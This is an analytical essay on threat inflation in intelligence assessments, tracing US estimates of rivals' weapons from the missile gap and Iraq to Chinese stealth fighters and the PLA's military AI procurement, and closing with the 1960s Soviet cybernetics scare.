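# Threat inflation in intelligence assessments of a rival's military AI programme

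## What is threat inflation, and how can it be shown?

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. Political scientists have studied it mainly in American foreign policy, and the phrase came into wide use after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Assessments of China now also draw complaints of threat inflation. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are trying to acquire artificial intelligence for many military jobs, and other governments have to judge, mostly from indirect evidence, how soon that effort will produce usable power.

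The PLA calls its military AI effort intelligentization. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) explain that, in the Chinese account of military modernisation, mechanization brought in machinery, informatization brings in networks and data, and intelligentization brings in AI and other new technologies. The three, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), went through thousands of PLA purchasing notices and urge Washington to invest in defences. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* that American assessments of the PLA often rest on poor evidence and worst-case reasoning. Both papers could be right, since a threat can be real and still be overstated.

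### Inflation, error, deceit and prudence

Scholars have not settled on one definition. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, describe threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond the "scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify", and admit that several of their own contributors find this definition imperfect. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves the term for people who knowingly exaggerate to persuade. Rosenberg uses "threat emphasis" for cases where someone sincerely believes the danger is huge and plays on fear to get action.

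The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* defines threat inflation more loosely, as any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, even if the speaker doesn't lie. Its example is a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire who hears a warning about avalanches, with stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but the speaker has left out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

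The looser reading suits intelligence work better because motive is hard to establish. Iraq is the standard example. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. An NIE is a formal judgement agreed among the agencies, with dissents recorded. The estimate's main conclusions were wrong, and people who have studied the episode closely still disagree about why.

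The political scientist Robert Jervis began his research believing that political pressure had produced the estimate of Iraq's weapons, then changed his mind. In a 2010 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he argued that intelligence services in countries opposed to the war had reached similar conclusions. He also saw no reason to assume that the CIA had yielded to pressure on weapons, since it had refused to affirm links between Saddam Hussein and terrorism even though the White House badly wanted it to. Thomas Powers, whose review had prompted Jervis's letter, disputed the claim about foreign services and replied that the error's size and its convenience to a White House bent on war were enough to explain it.

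*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) blames senior officials who chose intelligence because it was politically useful. By contrast, the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of the official inquiry, reports no evidence of political pressure on the analysts and attributes the failure to thin collection and careless analysis.

A definition of threat inflation that required proof of motive would leave the best-documented case unresolved. Whether the claims went beyond the evidence is a separate question, and an easier one to answer. Deceit is therefore only one cause of threat inflation, and an analyst who sincerely treats weak evidence as strong has still inflated the threat. An honest error is excusable only if the evidence supported the estimate and events then contradicted it.

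Prudent preparation also differs from threat inflation, because it need not involve any claim about what is likely. An analyst's best estimate is a central judgement of what is true, with no margin added for safety. A defence ministry may sensibly hedge by preparing for something worse than that estimate. The hedge becomes threat inflation when someone presents the worse case as the best estimate.

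### What an estimate can get wrong

An estimate of a rival's forces can be wrong about their size, their quality, how soon they will arrive, the rival's intentions, or how much confidence the whole judgement deserves. The Iraq estimate included figures for size (probably up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons) and timing (a nuclear device by the end of the decade).

The agencies were more restrained than the politicians about Hussein's intentions. Kaufmann notes that in October 2002 they thought he was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with such weapons, while the administration was describing him as a madman whom nobody could deter. Politicians can therefore inflate a threat even when the intelligence estimate is sound, so anyone checking for inflation has to specify whose statements they are examining.

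An assessment can also inflate a threat by overstating its certainty. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of Jervis's book on intelligence failure, Jervis faults the Iraq estimate more for its confidence ("slam dunk", in the phrase of the CIA director, George Tenet) than for its content. He considers the agencies' reading of Hussein much more plausible than the alternatives, but far from certain.

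The argument over the PLA and AI is mostly about pace. Chinese leaders say openly that they want an intelligentized force, and the PLA's purchasing notices show that it is working towards one. It is uncertain whether a given capability will be in service in two years or in ten, and the answer largely determines what other countries need to buy now. Analysts can underestimate pace as well as overestimate it. According to the WMD Commission, US agencies thought in November 1990 that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected.

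### Two tests

An outcome test compares an estimate with what later proved true, while an evidence test compares it with what its makers could have known when they made it.

The outcome test and the evidence test can produce different results. Suppose an analyst estimates in 2026 that a rival navy will have an AI-guided torpedo in service by 2028. The contract is public, the factory has delivered the first forty torpedoes, and the analyst has film of successful trials. Then a fire destroys the factory, and the torpedo enters service in 2031. The estimate fails the outcome test by three years but passes the evidence test, because nobody could have foreseen the fire. If the analyst had relied on a single speech by an admiral, the same estimate would have failed both tests.

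The WMD Commission applied both tests to Iraq. It found that the assessments were wrong and, separately, that they were badly made and badly communicated. It criticised the analysts for letting the hypothesis that Iraq still had hidden weapons become a presumption, until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did *not* have them. It did not fault them for starting from that hypothesis, given Hussein's record of using and concealing such weapons.

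The assessment of the aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy failed the evidence test. Most agencies judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but when Iraq said that they were for rockets, analysts took this for a cover story. Analysts thus counted both confirming and contradicting facts as support, an error that a reviewer could have caught in 2002 without knowing what was actually in Iraq.

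Realist scholars of international relations, who stress how little states can know about one another, doubt that the evidence test can show much. As Thrall and Cramer summarise the objection, a threat can always be read in many ways, and usually nobody can say which readings were implausible at the time. On this view, what looks like inflation is mostly a disagreement about worst cases that is settled only in hindsight.

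There is something to this, but it proves less than it seems to. Kaufmann offers four signs that separate threat inflation from "ordinary conservatism", and only one of them requires a ruling on what disinterested experts would find plausible. The other three concern the reasoning itself:

- worst-case claims on question after question, where the questions have little to do with one another;
- a double standard that lets alarming reports through on weaker evidence than reassuring ones;
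- circular argument, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from the weapons.

A critic can look for all of these in a document on the day it appears. The run of worst-case claims is good evidence of faulty reasoning but poor evidence of bad faith. Kaufmann thinks disinterested analysis is unlikely to produce such a run, but the commission's account shows how a shared presumption that Hussein was hiding things could bias the nuclear, chemical and biological judgements in the same direction without political pressure on the analysts.

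The outcome test also has limits. It settled the Iraq question because an army occupied the country and a survey group searched it, but nobody is going to search the PLA's servers. A warning can also change the outcome. If an alarming forecast leads to export controls that slow the rival down, the forecast will look inflated even if it was accurate. Predictions with dates attached can be checked once those dates pass, and they are worth checking. For most claims about Chinese military AI, though, we have to rely more on the evidence test.

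### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Satellite photographs helped to dispel the "missile gap" of around 1960, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, because analysts could use them to count launch sites. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which AI models run inside, how good they are or how many copies there are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that even direct assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often off target. Foreign analysts have the harder task of assessing these systems from a distance.

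Much of the technology is also civilian. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined the 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters were firms that report no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010, though many probably have informal ties to the state. State-owned enterprises and defence-linked research institutions still made up eleven of the fifteen biggest winners.

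The products are often familiar. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA notices seeking DJI drones, Unitree robotic dogs and commercially available language models. An analyst will overestimate China's military strength by counting all of its civilian AI, and underestimate it by counting only the state arsenals.

A rival may also have military equipment without being able to use it well. Analysts had counted Russian tanks and aircraft for decades, but Russia's performance in Ukraine still surprised them. The Watson Institute's *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and Resulting Nuclear Paradox* (2022) notes that Russia proved a weaker conventional power than many in the United States had imagined.

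Possession can mean even less with AI. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, so an army having a copy shows very little. The PLA wants AI decision aids partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, Probasco and colleagues report, but officers still have to know when the aids are wrong.

### From stated aim to skilled use

Outsiders do have open-source evidence, meaning public material such as journals, procurement notices, patents, speeches and news reports. Its value depends on how late a stage of a project it covers. The table shows the stages of evidence for a hypothetical targeting aid, software that picks out warships in satellite images. Each stage is a stronger sign of capability than the one above it.

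| Stage | What an outsider might find | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | A speech in which a commander calls for faster recognition of ships at sea | Whether anyone has started work |
| Research | A journal article by engineers whose model finds ships in radar images | Whether the method works beyond the test images |
| Request | A request for proposal (RFP), a public notice in which the PLA asks suppliers to offer a product that it does not yet have | Whether any supplier can build it |
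| Award | An award notice, which makes public that a supplier has won the contract | Whether the product arrives, and whether it works |
| Delivery | A record that a naval test unit has accepted the software | Whether it ever leaves the test unit |
| Fielding | Signs that operational units have the finished system | Whether crews understand it and trust it |
| Skilled use | Exercises or combat in which crews find the right ship through cloud and jamming, and pass its position on in time for a missile to hit | Whether the advantage survives once the enemy adapts |

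The PLA has requested tools similar to the invented aid. Among more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (RFPs) that it published in 2023 and 2024, Probasco and colleagues found some for software that recognises targets by combining optical satellite images, satellite radar and video, and others for tools that track ships by merging data from several kinds of sensor. Most of the RFPs have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The notices are no longer online and the report does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check its interpretation.

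McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The ratio of awards to requests, about one third, is a poor estimate of how often a request leads to a contract, because the award data have a gap in early 2023 and neither set includes classified purchases.

Secrecy complicates this scheme. A classified project can go from research to fielding without any public notice, so a missing award notice is weak evidence that nothing is happening. McFaul and colleagues say that their data almost certainly understate what the Chinese defence sector buys.

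An estimate of pace is a set of guesses about how long each of these steps takes. Sceptics of rapid AI-driven change, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, stress that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they are put into practice. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that goes straight from a speech to a fighting capability. But the short deadlines in the RFPs suggest that some steps can be quick. If a supplier can deliver a software prototype within six months, an analyst who borrows the timetable of a missile programme could put the early stages years too late. A fast software contract does little, however, to shorten the time needed to train crews to use the result well.

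## How accurate were past estimates of rivals' weapons?

The United States has been forecasting its rivals' weapons since the Second World War. Many of the forecasts gave numbers and dates, which historians can now compare with what happened. The errors were often large, and they included both overestimates and underestimates. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of the CIA office that drafted the early National Intelligence Estimates, calls the office's predictive record "decidedly mixed".

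### Two atomic bombs

The first great scare concerned a German atomic bomb. In May 1942 James Conant, a chemist who helped to direct the American atomic project, wrote that the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. The German army had given up hope of a usable bomb a few months earlier, and when Germany surrendered in 1945 its physicists had still not built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Conant and his colleagues knew next to nothing about the German work, so they reasoned from the facts that chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and that Germany still had first-rate physicists. The fear lasted until late 1944, when an American mission travelling behind the Allied armies seized German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Conant had offered a possibility rather than a best estimate, and it made sense for the Americans to hurry even if a German bomb was unlikely.

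By contrast, American analysts later underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the earliest the Soviets could have one was mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. They tested one on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its estimate on 20 September, after American aircraft had already collected debris from the explosion. Its analysts had overestimated the Soviet shortage of uranium ore, and they did not know how much of the American design Soviet spies had passed to Moscow.

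### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Within a few years the agencies were greatly overestimating the number of Soviet bombers. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the error to a 1955 air display, at which apparently the same ten aircraft flew round the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers concluded that at least 20 were operational and that the whole fleet, including aircraft under repair, might number 40. Analysts then overestimated the rate of production. In 1956 the agencies forecast roughly 700 to 800 heavy bombers by 1959 or 1960. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a US National Intelligence Estimate of August 1960, put the actual fleet at 135, including tankers.

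The record of the missile gap is fuller because the agencies kept revising their numbers and noted who dissented. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compares the NIE of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. The table adds the forecasts of August 1960 and September 1961. All figures are for operational intercontinental missile launchers, and dashes mark years without a published figure.

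| Forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | – | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | – | – | 200 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | 50 | 100 | 250 |
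| Actual launchers | 4 | 38 | 91 |

In August 1960, the US Army and Navy forecast more than twice as many Soviet launchers for mid-1963 as there turned out to be, and theirs was the lowest forecast. The CIA director's forecast was more than four times the true number, and the Air Force's was nearly eight times. In late 1957, Air Force intelligence had estimated that the Soviets would have 500 missiles in 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

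Parkinson and Potter trace the error mainly to the agencies not knowing that Soviet leaders had chosen to build only a few of their first intercontinental missile, the SS-6, which was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely. The agencies took continued test flights as a sign that a large deployment was coming. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact.

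The forecasts fail the outcome test. They do somewhat better on the evidence test, since the test flights were real and a secret decision is hard to detect. But in August 1960 the agencies admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range, and that they had relied partly on general arguments, including "our sense of the tempo" of the programme. Army intelligence objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Readers of that footnote could have seen the weakness a year before better intelligence exposed it.

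In June 1961, US agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers, though individual views ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum since published by the US State Department. In September, the US intelligence community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, based on new information that included the first firm sightings of deployment sites. Its forecast for mid-1963 proved right.

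The agencies underestimated the number of Soviet missiles that could reach Europe while overestimating the number that could reach America. In August 1960 they expected Soviet medium-range launchers to level off at 250. Thirteen months later they thought the Soviets already had 250 to 300, and expected 350 to 450 medium- and intermediate-range launchers by 1962 or 1963. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, estimated that the two errors roughly offset each other for 1963. The Soviets had concentrated on missiles for use against Europe, but American analysts had assumed that the United States would be the main target.

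### The Air Force's higher numbers

The US Air Force continued to give higher estimates than the CIA on later questions. Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*, a CIA collection of essays, describes two such disputes. In early 1963 the agencies could conclude only that the warhead of a new Soviet missile, the SS-8, weighed either about 3,500 pounds or about 17,500. By October most had settled on the lower figure, but the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not rule out 10,000 pounds or more. The dispute ended in November 1964, when the Soviets paraded the missile and its size showed that it could carry only 3,000 to 4,000 pounds.

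In the 1970s the Air Force and the CIA disagreed about the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber. The Air Force, working from photographs, thought it could reach the United States. The CIA used technical data from test flights and judged it a medium-range aircraft, a view that everyone eventually accepted. This account comes from former CIA officials, who may be more likely to remember the disputes they won.

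The Air Force was sometimes closer to the truth than the other agencies. In August 1960 the others expected the Soviet heavy bomber fleet to shrink to 100 by 1965, and the Air Force dissented with higher numbers. Wohlstetter found that American officials kept predicting such cuts through the 1960s and that the Soviets never cut as far as predicted. The Soviets also eventually passed the 700 intercontinental launchers that the Air Force had forecast, but four years late, which mattered a great deal to anyone deciding in 1960 what to build. They had 720 operational launchers in October 1967.

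### Too low in the 1960s, then too high again

After the missile gap was disproved, American forecasts consistently underestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter compared the 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that US defence secretaries made in their annual statements from 1962 to 1971 with what the Soviets had deployed by the date in question. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure exceeded it nine times. On average, the midpoint was 67 percent of the true number for intercontinental missiles, 74 percent for submarine-launched missiles, 77 percent for medium bombers and 91 percent for heavy bombers.

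The percentages for missiles make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the launchers already existed or were under construction when the forecasts were made. Wohlstetter therefore made a rough allowance for these launchers and compared predicted growth with actual growth. The Soviets added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the midpoint of the forecasts implied, and twice as many submarine-launched ones. This error was fairly close in size to the CIA director's fourfold error of 1960, when the Soviets were starting from almost nothing.

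Wohlstetter blamed the strategic theory that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few enemy cities. Many Americans believed this and supposed that Soviet leaders did too. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that he saw no indication that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as America's. The number of Soviet intercontinental launchers then rose from 340 in October 1966 to 720 in October 1967, and McNamara's department still expected the Soviets to slow down.

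The 51 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 51 independent tests would be, because they come from one department and describe one build-up. A single mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have made most of them wrong. Some were fairly accurate. The February 1962 forecast for mid-1967 was 350 to 650 intercontinental launchers, and the true figure was about 570. Wohlstetter was arguing against theorists who held that Washington invariably overestimated the Soviets and was in effect racing itself. The figures refute the claim that Washington always overestimated, but Wohlstetter did not claim a permanent bias the other way. He wrote that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate "and sometimes even get it right".

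In 1976 the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts write a rival assessment of Soviet aims from the same secret material the agencies used. The panel, called Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, accused the agencies of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. That was a fair explanation of why the agencies had underestimated Soviet forces in the 1960s, but Team B made errors in the other direction. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had about 235.

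Others besides Team B also overestimated Soviet weapons. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) re-examines the Soviet build-up of the 1970s and concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet intercontinental missiles could do. The "window" was a period in which a Soviet first strike could supposedly have destroyed most American land-based missiles. The CIA reviewed its forecasts in 1989 and found that those from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their intercontinental forces. Analysts had assumed that the rapid growth of the previous decade would continue, although growth in Soviet weapons procurement had nearly stopped in the mid-1970s.

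### Chinese stealth fighters and warheads

The best-known recent errors about China were underestimates. In a July 2009 speech in Chicago, US defence secretary Robert Gates cited official projections that China would have no fifth-generation fighters (the stealthy class that includes the American F-22) by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. By 2025 outside analysts counted hundreds of J-20s.

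Gates conceded in 2011 that the Chinese seemed to be further along than US intelligence had predicted. Analysts most likely underestimated China because they extrapolated from its slow progress with earlier fighters and jet engines. Gates had predicted only a handful of *comparable* aircraft, and experts still disagree about how well the J-20 compares with the F-22. The forecast may therefore have been right about quality, but it was wrong about both the number and the date.

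In 2020 the Pentagon's annual report to Congress estimated that China had a stock of nuclear warheads in the low 200s and forecast that it would at least double within a decade. In 2021, after researchers found hundreds of new missile silos in commercial satellite images, the Pentagon raised its forecast to as many as 700 warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030. Its 2022 report estimated that China already had more than 400 warheads, and its 2024 report estimated more than 600.

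The Pentagon's 2020 forecast that China's warhead stock would "at least double" appears to have been out by about eight years, though it was never strictly false because it gave only a minimum. China began much of the silo construction at about the time the Pentagon was writing, so the forecast may have been a reasonable reading of the evidence and still a poor guide to what followed. The later figures are also Pentagon estimates. Nobody outside China has counted the warheads, whereas analysts in the 1960s could at least count launchers in satellite images. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon said that the stock had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 as production slowed, but it kept its forecast of more than 1,000 by 2030.

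### What larger samples show

To measure how often estimates go wrong, and in which direction, researchers have to score every forecast in a large set, not just the famous cases. Miller (2021) scored nearly 200 testable judgements about which countries would seek or acquire nuclear weapons, taken from US National Intelligence Estimates of 1957 to 1966. Close to 80 percent were right. Accuracy rose from 39 percent for judgements made in 1957 to 92 percent for those made in 1960, and was above 80 percent in 1961 and 1963.

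The early errors were mostly false alarms. The percentages in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* imply that in 1957 and 1958 the agencies made 32 judgements that pointed towards nuclear weapons, of which 18 were wrong, and 11 that pointed away from them, of which 4 were wrong. They repeatedly suspected allies and neutrals such as Canada, Italy, Japan and Sweden. From 1960 to 1966 they got 8 of 51 judgements pointing towards weapons wrong (16 percent) and 13 of 105 pointing away (12 percent). Misses now outnumbered false alarms, but only because the agencies made twice as many judgements pointing away from weapons.

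Miller attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures and tests several other explanations. Better satellites are a poor explanation, because the estimates improved for the European allies and Japan, while the new Corona satellites were mostly used to observe other countries' nuclear programmes. Vaguer wording does not explain the improvement either, since the share of judgements too vague to score was no higher in the 1960s than in the 1950s. The sample shares a weakness with Wohlstetter's. It contains 20 judgements about West Germany and 20 about Japan, and an agency that has made up its mind about a country is likely to be right or wrong about it several times in a row.

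Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, and subject experts later checked what had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the probability was on the correct side of even odds. When the analysts erred, they were usually underconfident. Their forecasts fitted events better after the researchers moved the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent, for example from 75 to 90. The analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored another 2,013 forecasts, which the analysts had expressed in words such as "likely", and again found high accuracy and too little confidence.

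These results are encouraging about intelligence analysts in general, but they transfer poorly to weapons programmes. The Canadian forecasts mostly looked ahead a year or less. In a typical one, an analyst judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. Forecasting how many missiles a rival will have in five years is a different kind of task. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, although accuracy remained good when they included them with neutral or partial scores.

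A much larger survey points the other way. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They attended four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each person rated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was to be true. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 or 58 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

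Both studies use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. Friedman's officials averaged 0.280, and most of them would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question. The two groups answered different questions, so a direct comparison is unfair, but a gap that wide needs explaining. Friedman measured quick answers to a survey, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished intelligence reports. Friedman suggests that an organisation's procedures may reduce its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

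The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they were asked to assess. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 questions paired this way, they added up to 110 percent, and the total was too high for 244 of the questions. Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives and suggests that it may contribute to threat inflation.

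False positives may lead to threat inflation, but that depends on the question. An official asked whether the rival will have the weapon by 2028 will tend to put the chance too high. If asked whether the programme will fail, the same official will tend to overestimate the chance of failure and so become complacent. Governments ask their intelligence services about dangers more often than about a rival's failures, so in practice the bias probably leads them to overestimate threats. Friedman did not test that, since the survey mixed questions about threats with questions about defence budgets, oil exports and elections.

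### Steady bias or overcorrection?

The record does not support a steady upward bias. Counterexamples include ten years of low forecasts in the 1960s, the Soviet bomb, which came earlier than expected, and the two recent errors about China. Studies of larger samples do not show a steady upward bias either. Miller found a strong lean towards false alarms, but it disappeared within about three years, and the Canadian analysts were cautious in both directions. Friedman also cites a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of 99 forecasts by US analysts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

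Wohlstetter describes a different pattern, in which a public error "encourages a swing to the opposite extreme". On this account, the agencies overestimated Soviet missiles after Sputnik partly because the Soviets had just tested one earlier than they expected, and underestimated them in the 1960s because the missile gap had embarrassed them. The swing back in the 1970s fits this pattern. So does Iraq, where American analysts underestimated how close the country was to a bomb before 1991 and then, in 2002, reported weapons that did not exist. Mandel and Barnes describe a similar pressure, which they call "accountability ping-pong", in which critics punish an agency for one kind of error and it becomes more tolerant of the other.

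The idea that agencies overcorrect after a surprise is plausible, but the evidence for it is a handful of swings identified in hindsight. With enough surprises to choose from, one can nearly always find an earlier one that would explain a given error. Some cases also fit the idea badly. The agencies overestimated Soviet missiles soon after they had overestimated Soviet bombers, and nine years after the shock of the J-20, the Pentagon still forecast too few Chinese warheads. The agencies in Miller's study responded to their early failures by becoming more accurate, not complacent. A recent surprise is therefore a reason to check the next estimate for overcorrection, but a weak basis for predicting which way that estimate will be wrong.

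The causes of the individual errors are a better guide. Analysts tended to overestimate a rival's weapons when they treated an early sign, such as a test flight, a boast or a fly-past, as proof that a large force was coming. They tended to underestimate when they assumed that a rival wanted only what they would have wanted in its place, or would take as long as it had before. Both mistakes can occur in the same document, as they did in the estimates of 1960.

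### What the famous cases leave out

The best-known errors in estimating rivals' weapons are famous because they were large and politically damaging. Good estimates get less attention. For example, the September 1961 forecast that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 intercontinental launchers in mid-1963 was good, but it is little known. A list of famous errors therefore makes estimates look worse than they are on average. It is also weak evidence of how often estimates are too high rather than too low, even if it contains four of each.

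Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not systematically track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so do not know what biases they have. The larger existing samples cover nuclear intentions in one decade, Canadian political forecasts in another, and survey answers, and none is representative of forecasts about weapons.

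Underestimates are also easier to discover than overestimates. A rival exposes an underestimate when it publicly tests a bomb or flies a new aircraft. An overestimate usually comes to light only if someone can search the places where the weapons are supposed to be, so an overestimate of the PLA's AI software could go unnoticed for years.

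## What happened in earlier alarms about a rival's AI?

Americans have feared at least twice before that another country was about to overtake them in AI. In the early 1960s the rival was the Soviet Union, and in the early 1980s it was Japan. Historians have since studied the inner workings of both programmes.

### A plan to run an economy by computer

The alarm about the Soviet Union concerned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. In the Soviet Union the word covered what Americans called artificial intelligence and much more. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains why in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). Soviet newspapers had denounced cybernetics as a pseudo-science under Stalin. After his death, scientists who wanted reform championed it, and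 fields that the regime had suppressed came back under its name. Genetics, for example, became "biological cybernetics".

In October 1961 the cybernetics council of the Soviet Academy of Sciences published a book called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, just in time for a Communist Party congress. The book proposed linking computer centres across the country into a single automated system for controlling the economy. The congress adopted a new party programme that promised wide use of cybernetics, computers and control systems in industry, planning and management. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

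The CIA set up a special branch to study the subject. On 15 October 1962 its head, John Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of Defence Secretary Robert McNamara. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to the president, writing as a private citizen because the CIA had taken no official position. Ford warned that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the contest with the West through cybernetics, and that the United States had nothing comparable.

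Schlesinger passed the warning on to Robert Kennedy on 20 October, in the middle of the missile crisis. Less than a week after one analyst's informal talk, the warning had become a forecast with a date. By 1970, Schlesinger wrote, the Soviet Union "may have a radically new production technology", in which self-teaching computers managed whole groups of industries. He concluded that if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

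### Wiesner's panel

In late November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare American and Soviet work. Wiesner was well placed to judge, since he had run the electrical engineering department at MIT and regarded Norbert Wiener as his mentor. He gathered a panel that included the mathematician John Tukey, the psychologist George Miller and the economist Kenneth Arrow. It met several times in 1963 and broke up after Kennedy's assassination, when Wiesner resigned.

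Arrow thought that Soviet work on mathematical planning went no further than what American corporations were already doing. The Soviets were collecting masses of economic data, he wrote, but nobody had worked out how to use them. His letter is dated 1 November 1962, four weeks before Kennedy asked for the study, although Gerovitch presents Arrow's view as part of the panel's evaluation. The letter went to Walter Heller, the president's chief economic adviser, and a copy is among Schlesinger's papers. The White House therefore had a leading economist's objections within a fortnight of Schlesinger's memo.

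Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who took part in the panel's work, recalled in his 1991 memoirs that the panel had dismissed a thick CIA report as a "fairy story". Memories that old are imperfect evidence, but Simon also pointed out that the panel had a reason to say the opposite, because a frightening report would have brought American AI researchers all the money they could use.

Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find bottled champagne. He probably did not see the military plants, so he learned more about the civilian economy than about Soviet computing as a whole, but Schlesinger's forecast was about the civilian economy.

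The alarm continued despite the panel's doubts. In February 1963 George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré, sent Wiesner a manuscript in which he warned that a "computer-gap" would soon replace the missile gap as a public worry. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", but he sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's further research. As late as 1967 the commander of the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division wrote that a computerised system of control "could be imposed upon us" from Moscow.

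### The CIA's report on Soviet AI

The CIA's own study of Soviet AI was calmer than these warnings. In *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, the CIA (1964) called AI a "far out" field in which researchers had only scratched the surface, and said nobody could yet evaluate its potential. The analysts relied mainly on open Soviet literature available by 1 May 1964. They acknowledged that a significant part of the work on self-teaching machines had apparently not been published, and that for some meetings they had only the titles of the papers.

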